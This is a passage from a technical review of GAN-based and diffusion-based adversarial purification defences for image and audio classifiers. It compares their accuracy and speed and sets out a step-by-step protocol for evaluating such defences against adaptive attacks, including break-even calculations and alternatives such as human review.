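The last two rows come from Huang and colleagues and use the same classifier architecture, which scores 96.4% without a defence. The GAN rows combine several studies. Defense-GAN's clean accuracy is from *Invert and Defend*, the single-pass figure is APE-GAN's, and both times are from Zhang and colleagues, whose purifier is also a single-pass GAN. APE-GAN's classifier scored only 90.1% without a defence, so APE-GAN lost less clean accuracy than DiffPure or adversarial training did.

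The empty cells for GANs matter more than that small loss. Carlini and Wagner fooled APE-GAN on every CIFAR-10 image with an average $L_2$ change of 0.72. A limit of 8/255 per pixel value allows an $L_2$ change of up to 1.74, but only if every value changes by the full 8/255, and their attack did not limit the change to individual values. APE-GAN's robust accuracy at 8/255 is probably very low, though nobody seems to have measured it. Defense-GAN's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 hardly matters, because it gets most images wrong even without an attack.

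### Are GANs still faster?

Single-pass GANs are faster than diffusion purifiers, but GANs that search are not always faster. Chai and colleagues needed 30 to 45 seconds to reconstruct a photograph with StyleGAN2, while *NADD* takes 1.08 seconds for an ImageNet picture on an H100, a high-end graphics card. But times from different papers are hard to compare. *NADD* reports 4.1 seconds per ImageNet picture for DiffPure, while Huang and colleagues report about 53.

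Diffusion purifiers are also getting faster. Huang and colleagues' purifier, DBLP, reduces a public image generator's many denoising steps to a few at most, and uses a map of the image's edges to preserve outlines. It takes about 0.2 seconds per ImageNet picture, which is still too slow for ordinary video.

DBLP gives up one advantage of DiffPure because it trains on PGD attacks against a particular classifier, much as single-pass GANs do. Its robustness figures should also be read with caution. On ImageNet at 8/255, it scored 74.2% under 200 steps of PGD but 63.0% under only ten steps of Diff-PGD, an attack that computes gradients through a diffusion purifier. Wang and colleagues note that Diff-PGD doesn't average over random draws, so a stronger attack would probably lower the figure further.

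Some image generators are fast diffusion models trained with the help of a discriminator. A purifier trained this way would use part of a GAN but not its generator. DBLP doesn't use a discriminator, and its training loss requires only that different points on the path from noise to image lead to the same result, and that this result matches the clean image.

A faster purifier is also faster to attack. At 4.1 seconds per run, the 4,000 purifications in Dou and colleagues' attack would take more than four and a half hours for one image. At 3.5 milliseconds per run they would take 14 seconds, or less than one second for a single-pass GAN without randomness, which wouldn't need the 20 repeated runs per step. To save time, Wang and colleagues attacked a three-step substitute, which took 2.3 minutes per image.

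## When is a GAN-based defence appropriate, and how should it be tested?

A GAN-based defence is worth using if it prevents more harm under attack than it causes on ordinary inputs, and if no simpler defence does better. Both conditions depend on the classifier, the data and the attacker, so a defender has to test them in each case. The quickest tests should come first, because they can rule out a GAN before anyone spends weeks designing attacks on it.

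### Step 1: State what the attacker knows and may change

Athalye and colleagues recommend making claims specific enough to disprove. One of their examples is 90% accuracy against an attacker with full white-box access who may change each pixel value by up to 0.031, or about 8/255. Nobody can disprove the claim that a system is "robust to adversarial attacks", because it doesn't specify how much the attacker may change the input or what the attacker knows about the system.

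The defender may keep some things secret, but Athalye and colleagues would assume that every attacker at least knows the architecture and training method and can submit queries. Carlini and colleagues add that a secret is reasonable only if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker can't work it out from the system's answers.

Defense-GAN's random starting codes can meet both conditions, since the program draws new ones for each input. The generator's weights don't meet the first, because replacing them means training another GAN and perhaps retraining the classifier. A replacement might not help much, since the attack that Wang and colleagues built on one diffusion purifier also worked on eight others.

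The claim should also specify which errors matter. The owner of a malware filter worries about malicious programs that the filter labels harmless, but may not care if an attacker gets a harmless program blocked.

### Step 2: Check that the generator can reproduce every class

Next, the defender passes unattacked images through the purifier. These images should not have been used to train the GAN or choose its settings. For each class, the defender measures how far the reconstructions are from the originals and how often the classifier's label changes, then looks at the worst cases. Distance alone isn't enough, because a Q reconstructed as an O can still be close to the original image.

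If a purifier that searches for a latent code does badly on some class, the defender can rerun it with more starts and more steps. If the reconstructions improve, the original search was too short. If they don't, the generator may be unable to produce such images, or the search may be getting stuck however long it runs. To tell these apart, the defender can test the purifier on images the generator produced. Some code reproduces each of these images exactly, so any failure to reconstruct them comes from the search.

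The number of test images limits how low an error rate this step can establish. If the purifier makes no errors on 100 images of a class, its true error rate on that class could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out an error rate above 1% takes about 300 images with no errors. A defender who cannot find that many images of a rare class probably also had too few to train a generator on it.

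### Step 3: Count the errors that the defence causes

The defender then runs the bare and defended systems on the same unattacked images and counts, for each class, the images that the bare classifier gets right and the defended system gets wrong. Setting a limit on this count for each class beforehand helps, because the defender may otherwise be tempted to accept any result with a good average.

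If the purifier uses random numbers, the defender must first decide how many cleaned copies the classifier will see and how to combine the classifier's answers. This choice can matter more than the purifier's design. Lin and colleagues found that, on questions about text in photographs, one diffusion purifier lowered clean accuracy by 10.8 points when they averaged the scores from four copies, and by 4.0 points when they took a vote among 20.

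They chose the rule for each defence on unattacked images and kept it fixed when measuring accuracy under attack. They then repeated the main tests on separate inputs. Without these precautions, a defender can pick a different rule for each test and report two good figures, even though no single system achieves both.

### Step 4: Attack the whole pipeline

The attacks must target the purifier and the classifier together. For a GAN purifier, a reasonable minimum is:

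1. A gradient attack through both networks. If the purifier searches for a code, BPDA can stand in for the gradient of the search.
2. A search of the generator's latent codes for images that are close to the original but mislabelled, with the random shifts that Jalal and colleagues used.
3. A transfer attack, using adversarial examples made against the bare classifier and against a separately trained copy of the defence.
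4. An attack that uses only the system's labels. The boundary attack, for example, starts from an image that already gets a wrong label and moves it towards the original while keeping the label wrong.
5. Random noise. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying at least 10,000 random changes per image.

If the purifier is random, the attacker should average each gradient over several runs.

Attacks on long purification processes used to rely on approximate gradients, partly because the standard way to calculate exact ones stores the intermediate results of every step, which takes a lot of memory. Checkpointing stores only some of these results and recomputes the rest, which uses less memory but takes longer. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) presents a way to attack iterative, randomised purifiers with exact gradients, and warns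 that such purifiers are particularly vulnerable when attackers compute the gradients accurately.

Even exact gradients can shrink or explode over a search as long as Defense-GAN's, so the search of latent codes remains necessary.

An image counts as safe only if it survives all the attacks. For a set of attacks $A$ and $N$ test images,

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_{a \in A} \mathbf{1}\big[f(g(a(x_i))) = y_i\big],$$

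where $g$ is the purifier, $f$ the classifier and $y_i$ the correct label. The bracket is worth 1 if the system gets the attacked image right and 0 if it doesn't, so a single successful attack makes the minimum 0.

If the defender changes the system after seeing these results, someone has to design a new attack for the new version. Athalye and colleagues liken the last adaptive attack to a final evaluation on test data.

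### Step 5: Check that the attacks were strong enough

When an attack fails, either the defence is robust or the attack is weak. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a "binarization test" to distinguish the two. The tester turns the classifier's task into a choice between two labels, set up so that an adversarial example is guaranteed to exist within the perturbation allowed for each test image. The tester then runs the same attack on this easier problem. If the attack misses these examples, its failure against the original defence is weak evidence of robustness.

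Several cheaper checks also catch broken attacks:

- **Raise the budget.** Accuracy should never go up. At a budget of 0.5 per pixel value, an attacker can turn every image solid grey, so no classifier should do better than guessing.
- **Double the number of steps.** If the attack succeeds more often, it had not finished. Carlini and colleagues say that white-box attacks on colour photographs at 8/255 generally settle within 100 or 1,000 steps, while black-box attacks can need over 100,000 queries. Lin and colleagues extended their adaptive attack from 60 steps to 180 for this reason.
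- **Fix the random numbers.** An attack that fails even when it knows exactly what the purifier will do is probably not working.
- **Compare the types of attack.** Gradient attacks should beat attacks that see only the system's answers.

Defense-GAN's published results fail both the budget check and the comparison of attack types. A defence that passes every check may still be weak. Carlini and colleagues call their checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient" and warn against following it without thinking about the particular defence.

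### Step 6: Compare with simpler defences, then measure the delay

A purifier should be compared with the same classifier without it, and that classifier should already have some defence, because an undefended one is too easy to improve on. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* examined nine such defences, mostly added to classifiers that were already robust. None significantly improved on ordinary robust classifiers, and four weakened the underlying classifier.

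One of the four, AID-Purifier, uses a small network trained to tell clean images from attacked ones, and changes each image until that network classifies it as clean. Putting it in front of a robust classifier added computation and reduced robust accuracy from 49.3% to 43.8%.

Every comparison should include an adversarially trained classifier, both on its own and behind the GAN-based purifier. Athalye and colleagues tried this combination with PixelDefend, a purifier that uses a generative model other than a GAN, and found it no more robust than the adversarially trained classifier alone.

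A GAN-based defence should also be compared with simple image processing. Most such methods have a strength setting, and a defender can make them look bad by choosing a poor one. Lin and colleagues gave each simple method the strongest setting that reduced clean accuracy no more than the purifier did. At its setting, JPEG compression did far worse than the diffusion purifier. Much heavier compression kept 68.3% accuracy against attackers unaware of the defence, but reduced clean accuracy by 7.5 points instead of 3.0.

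The last thing to measure is delay, on the hardware that will run the system. The nine test-time defences made classification between 2 and 518 times slower, so a classifier that takes 5 milliseconds would take between 10 milliseconds and 2.6 seconds. If a vehicle or a payment system has to wait for the answer, the delay for the slowest 1% of inputs matters as well as the average. Small devices may not be able to run the GAN at all, as Ndayipfukamiye and colleagues also note.

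If the developers use a GAN only in training, there is no purifier to attack or test for speed. They should instead check the labels of the generated data and train a second classifier in the same way but without the GAN, as Abdelaty and colleagues did when they tested GADoT.

### When do the added errors pay off?

Suppose a classifier labels 95% of clean inputs correctly, but only 5% of attacked ones. With a GAN in front of it, the classifier labels 90% of clean inputs and 60% of attacked ones correctly. These figures are invented, but this kind of trade-off is common.

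Let $q$ be the share of all inputs that are attacked. The defended system makes fewer errors overall if

$$0.90(1-q) + 0.60q > 0.95(1-q) + 0.05q.$$

Collecting the terms gives $0.55q > 0.05(1-q)$, so the GAN reduces total errors only if $q$ is greater than $0.05/0.60$, or 8.3%. If attackers altered 100 of 10,000 inputs, the GAN would prevent 55 errors on those 100 and add 495 on the other 9,900.

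Now suppose an adaptive attack cuts accuracy on attacked inputs with the purifier from 60% to 10%. The purifier's gain on those inputs falls from 55 points to 5, the same as its loss on clean ones, so the break-even share of attacks rises to 50%. Few systems will ever receive that many attacks. The purifier seemed worthwhile only because the earlier test was weak.

Errors don't all cost the same, however. Let an error on an attacked input cost $k$ times as much as one on a clean input. If the defence loses $L$ in clean accuracy and gains $G$ in accuracy under attack, it reduces the total cost when

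$$q > \frac{L}{L + kG}.$$

Here are the break-even shares for the same invented system:

| Cost of an error on an attacked input, relative to a clean one | 60% accuracy under attack | 10% accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 31.3% | 83.3% |
| Equal | 8.3% | 50.0% |
| 10 times | 0.9% | 9.1% |
| 100 times | 0.09% | 1.0% |

The top row could describe a photo app, where a prank mislabels one picture but ordinary errors annoy customers every day. The bottom row is closer to a system that controls entry to a building, where a false rejection means a short wait and a successful attack lets an intruder in. Even the weaker defence might be worthwhile in that case.

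The formula assumes that attacks arrive at a fixed rate, but an attacker who fails can try again with another image. If the defended system stops 60% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes five will succeed at least once 92% of the time. Where one success is enough to do the damage, 60% robust accuracy protects much less than the calculation suggests, unless the system locks people out after a few failures.

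An adversarially trained classifier is another alternative to the GAN. Suppose it scores 88% on clean inputs and 50% under attack, both lower than the GAN's original 90% and 60%. Once the adaptive attack reduces the GAN's accuracy under attack to 10%, the GAN is never the best choice. The bare classifier makes the fewest errors when fewer than 13.5% of inputs are attacked, and the adversarially trained classifier does above that rate.

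### Cleaning only suspicious inputs

A defender can reduce the harm to clean inputs by purifying only inputs that look suspicious. In the invented example, suppose a detector flags 10% of clean inputs and the purifier damages them at its usual rate. The loss of clean accuracy then drops from 5 points to 0.5. If the detector also flags 80% of attacked inputs, accuracy under attack is 49%, because the classifier is right on 60% of the attacked inputs that are purified and 5% of those that are not (0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 5%). The share of attacked inputs at which the defence breaks even falls from 8.3% to 1.1%.

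This is optimistic, because detectors tend to flag unusual inputs, which a generator probably reconstructs worst. It still shows why the idea is attractive.

Kayhan and Yan (2026), in *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, built such a system for recordings. Their attacker starts with a fake voice and changes it slightly so that a deepfake detector accepts it as real. The defence works in three stages:

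1. It cleans a copy of the recording lightly and measures how much the detector's score changes.
2. If the change is below a threshold, set using unattacked recordings, the original goes to the detector untouched.
3. If the change is above the threshold, the system cleans the recording much more strongly and uses that version.

Light cleaning changes the score of an attacked recording far more than that of an ordinary one, so the system needs no clean original for comparison. Strongly cleaning every recording would be risky because it can remove the faint traces that reveal a fake voice. Kayhan and Yan tested the system with three deepfake detectors and three kinds of attack. They report that it outperformed nine other defences, barely affected unattacked recordings and remained effective against an attacker who knew about the system.

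Their purifier is a diffusion model, and the approach may suit some GANs better than others. A single-pass GAN can make small corrections, but Defense-GAN replaces the whole image, so it has no light cleaning setting and could shift the classifier's score on ordinary images too. The design also does not save all the cleaning time, since every input still needs the light cleaning pass.

The signal may also be less reliable elsewhere. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) tried a similar test on images, using a simple smoothing filter instead of a purifier. It separated attacked fakes from clean fakes well when it used the deepfake detector that the attack had targeted. The signal collapsed when the researchers used a different detector, or compared attacked images with real photographs that had only been JPEG-compressed. A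 website that receives many compressed photographs would wrongly flag many of them.

Estimating how strongly to clean each input is also difficult. Lin and colleagues tested SSNI, a diffusion purifier that sets a separate noise level for each image, on web shop pages. It kept 56.7% accuracy against attackers unaware of the defence, while a fixed noise level with the same accuracy on clean images kept 75.0%. The attacks used smooth, visible changes that the estimator treated as normal content, so SSNI hardly raised the noise level for attacked images.

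An attacker who knows about the detector can either keep the input below the detection threshold and fool the bare classifier, where our invented system scores only 5%, or deliberately trigger the detector and fool the classifier on the cleaned image. The tester has to try both attacks on every image. *FlowPure* (2025), a purifier that learns a continuous path from attacked images to clean ones, can also serve as a detector and achieves near-perfect detection of PGD attacks. But those attacks were not designed to get around the defence, so the result is little evidence of how it would handle either attack described here.

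### Asking a person when the labels differ

The system can also classify both the raw and the cleaned version of each input, and send the input to a person when the labels differ. This catches every error the defence introduces on unattacked inputs, because the raw version is then labelled correctly and the cleaned version is not. It also catches attacks that cause only one of the two versions to be misclassified.

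Attacks of the second kind do occur. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) tested systems that check whether a recording comes from the person it is supposed to. The researchers attacked each system through its purifier, then ran the same recordings with and without the purifier. For a purifier called PnP-Gaussian, the error rate was 53.3% with it and 1.2% without it. (This is the equal error rate, measured at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common.)

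Nearly all of those errors occurred only with the purifier in place. Removing it would not have solved the problem, since an attack designed for the system without it raised the error rate to 69.4%. But a system that compared its answers with and without the purifier would have had a good chance of detecting the attack on the purifier. The same paper uses the difference between the scores before and after cleaning to detect attacks, with a threshold chosen for an acceptable rate of false alarms on clean recordings.

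The main drawback is the time people spend reviewing inputs. In the invented example, clean accuracy falls from 95% to 90%, so the two versions must get different labels on at least 5% of clean inputs. A service with 100,000 inputs a day would send at least 5,000 of them to reviewers. At 30 seconds each, that is nearly 42 hours of work every day, even without any attacks.

Reviewers also have to be able to answer correctly. A person can usually read a slightly altered road sign, but may not be able to tell a good fake voice from a real one or spot a malicious network connection.

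An attacker can get past the comparison by getting the same wrong label for both versions. Adversarial images inside the generator's range are well suited to this. The extra condition may require a larger change to the image, so the comparison could still offer some protection. Measuring how much requires an attack on both paths together.

An attacker may also target how cases are assigned to reviewers. In *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025) studied systems that learn to pass each case to the model or human expert best able to handle it. They designed small changes to the input that send a case to the wrong expert, or to one the attacker has chosen. In one hypothetical example, the attacker's partner is a specialist doctor who is paid for each case. The attacks can also overload an expert.

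A rule based on conflicting labels has the same weakness. Anyone who can make the labels differ can fill the review queue, and tired reviewers miss the inputs that matter. Montreuil and colleagues propose a training method that makes a learned allocation rule more robust. A defender with a fixed rule could limit how many reviews one user can cause, but an attacker with many accounts could get around the limit.

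### Rejecting poor reconstructions

For a purifier that searches for the generator's closest match to an input, the safeguard that needs the least extra computation is to refuse any input the generator cannot reproduce closely, since the program has already calculated the distance between the two. Refusing these inputs prevents the worst errors on ordinary inputs, such as a photograph of an object the generator has never seen. The system also needs a way to handle the inputs it refuses. A website can ask for another photograph, but a car that refuses to read a sign must still decide what to do next.

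A rejection threshold will reject inputs from some classes more often than others. A threshold that rejects 1% of inputs overall could reject half of a class that makes up 2% of the inputs. A defender should therefore plot clean accuracy against the threshold separately for each class.

Carlini and Wagner showed how to attack such a rule when they broke MagNet, which rejects inputs that its autoencoders rebuild badly. They added a penalty for being detected to their usual attack:

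$$\min_{x'} \; \|x' - x\|_2^2 + c\,\ell_c(x') + d \sum_j \max\big(D_j(x') - \tau_j,\, 0\big).$$

The first term keeps the change small, and $\ell_c$ falls as the classifier's output moves towards the attacker's target label. $D_j$ is the score of detector $j$, and $\tau_j$ is its threshold. The last term is zero once every detector accepts the image, even if the scores are only just within the thresholds.

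They ran this attack on their own copies of the autoencoders and set the thresholds to reject 1% of ordinary images, while the real system rejected only 0.1%. An image that passed this stricter test was likely to pass the real one.

*Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) finds a related weakness in the detection of AI-generated images, where adversarial changes can mislead detectors that recognise these images by how well a generative model can rebuild them.

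An attacker might succeed without fooling the classifier, by getting legitimate inputs rejected. For example, an attacker could stop parcels with a sticker that makes a scanner reject them. Testers should therefore also measure the smallest change that gets a legitimate input rejected.

### Conditions that favour a GAN

A GAN is most likely to be suitable when all of these hold:

- **The data are narrow.** The images show a few kinds of object in similar conditions, the labels depend on features that the generator reproduces well, and there are plenty of examples of every class.
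- **The classifier has to stay as it is.** The defender bought it, cannot retrain it, or would have to repeat a long approval process after any change. Otherwise adversarial training is usually the better choice.
- **The attacker is weak.** The attacker cannot get a copy of the system or train a good imitation of it, and can make only a few attempts.

Suppose a company uses a purchased classifier to read printed serial numbers on returned goods. The camera and lighting never change, and fraudsters mostly reuse patterns that fooled some public model. Staff check any number missing from the company's records. A small GAN could probably reproduce images of the serial numbers well, and the staff check would catch many of the remaining errors.

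The third condition needs the most evidence. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence, because stopping such an attacker is the bare minimum and doesn't suggest that the defence will survive anything else. That is the right standard for research claims. A company may still have good reasons to think that its present attackers are unsophisticated, but they can learn, so a purifier that stops them this year may not stop them next year. The company should keep checking whether the attacks have changed.

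Even against weak attackers, there are alternatives to a GAN. *FlowPure* reports no loss of clean accuracy with a version designed for known attacks, and the best results at the time against attackers who do not account for the purifier. A GAN should at least match the newer purifiers on the defender's own data, or be fast enough to justify weaker results.

### Conditions that rule one out

Any one of the following is enough to reject a GAN purifier:

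- The generator fails on a class that matters, or the labels depend on details that it loses.
- An attacker can obtain the system, or can imitate it and try many times, and the complete pipeline has not survived an adaptive attack.
- Attacks are rarer than the break-even share, after allowing for the cost of each kind of error.
- An adversarially trained classifier is available and does at least as well on both clean and attacked inputs.
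- The purifier is too slow, or the system has no safe way to handle an input that it rejects.
- Someone will use the cleaned image for another purpose, such as a diagnosis, where a missing or invented detail could do harm even if the label is right.

A GAN that fails as a purifier may still be useful in testing. Ndayipfukamiye and colleagues suggest using GANs to propose attacks, which human experts then check. In that role the generator never processes live inputs, so its mistakes take up some of the experts' time but cannot change a label.
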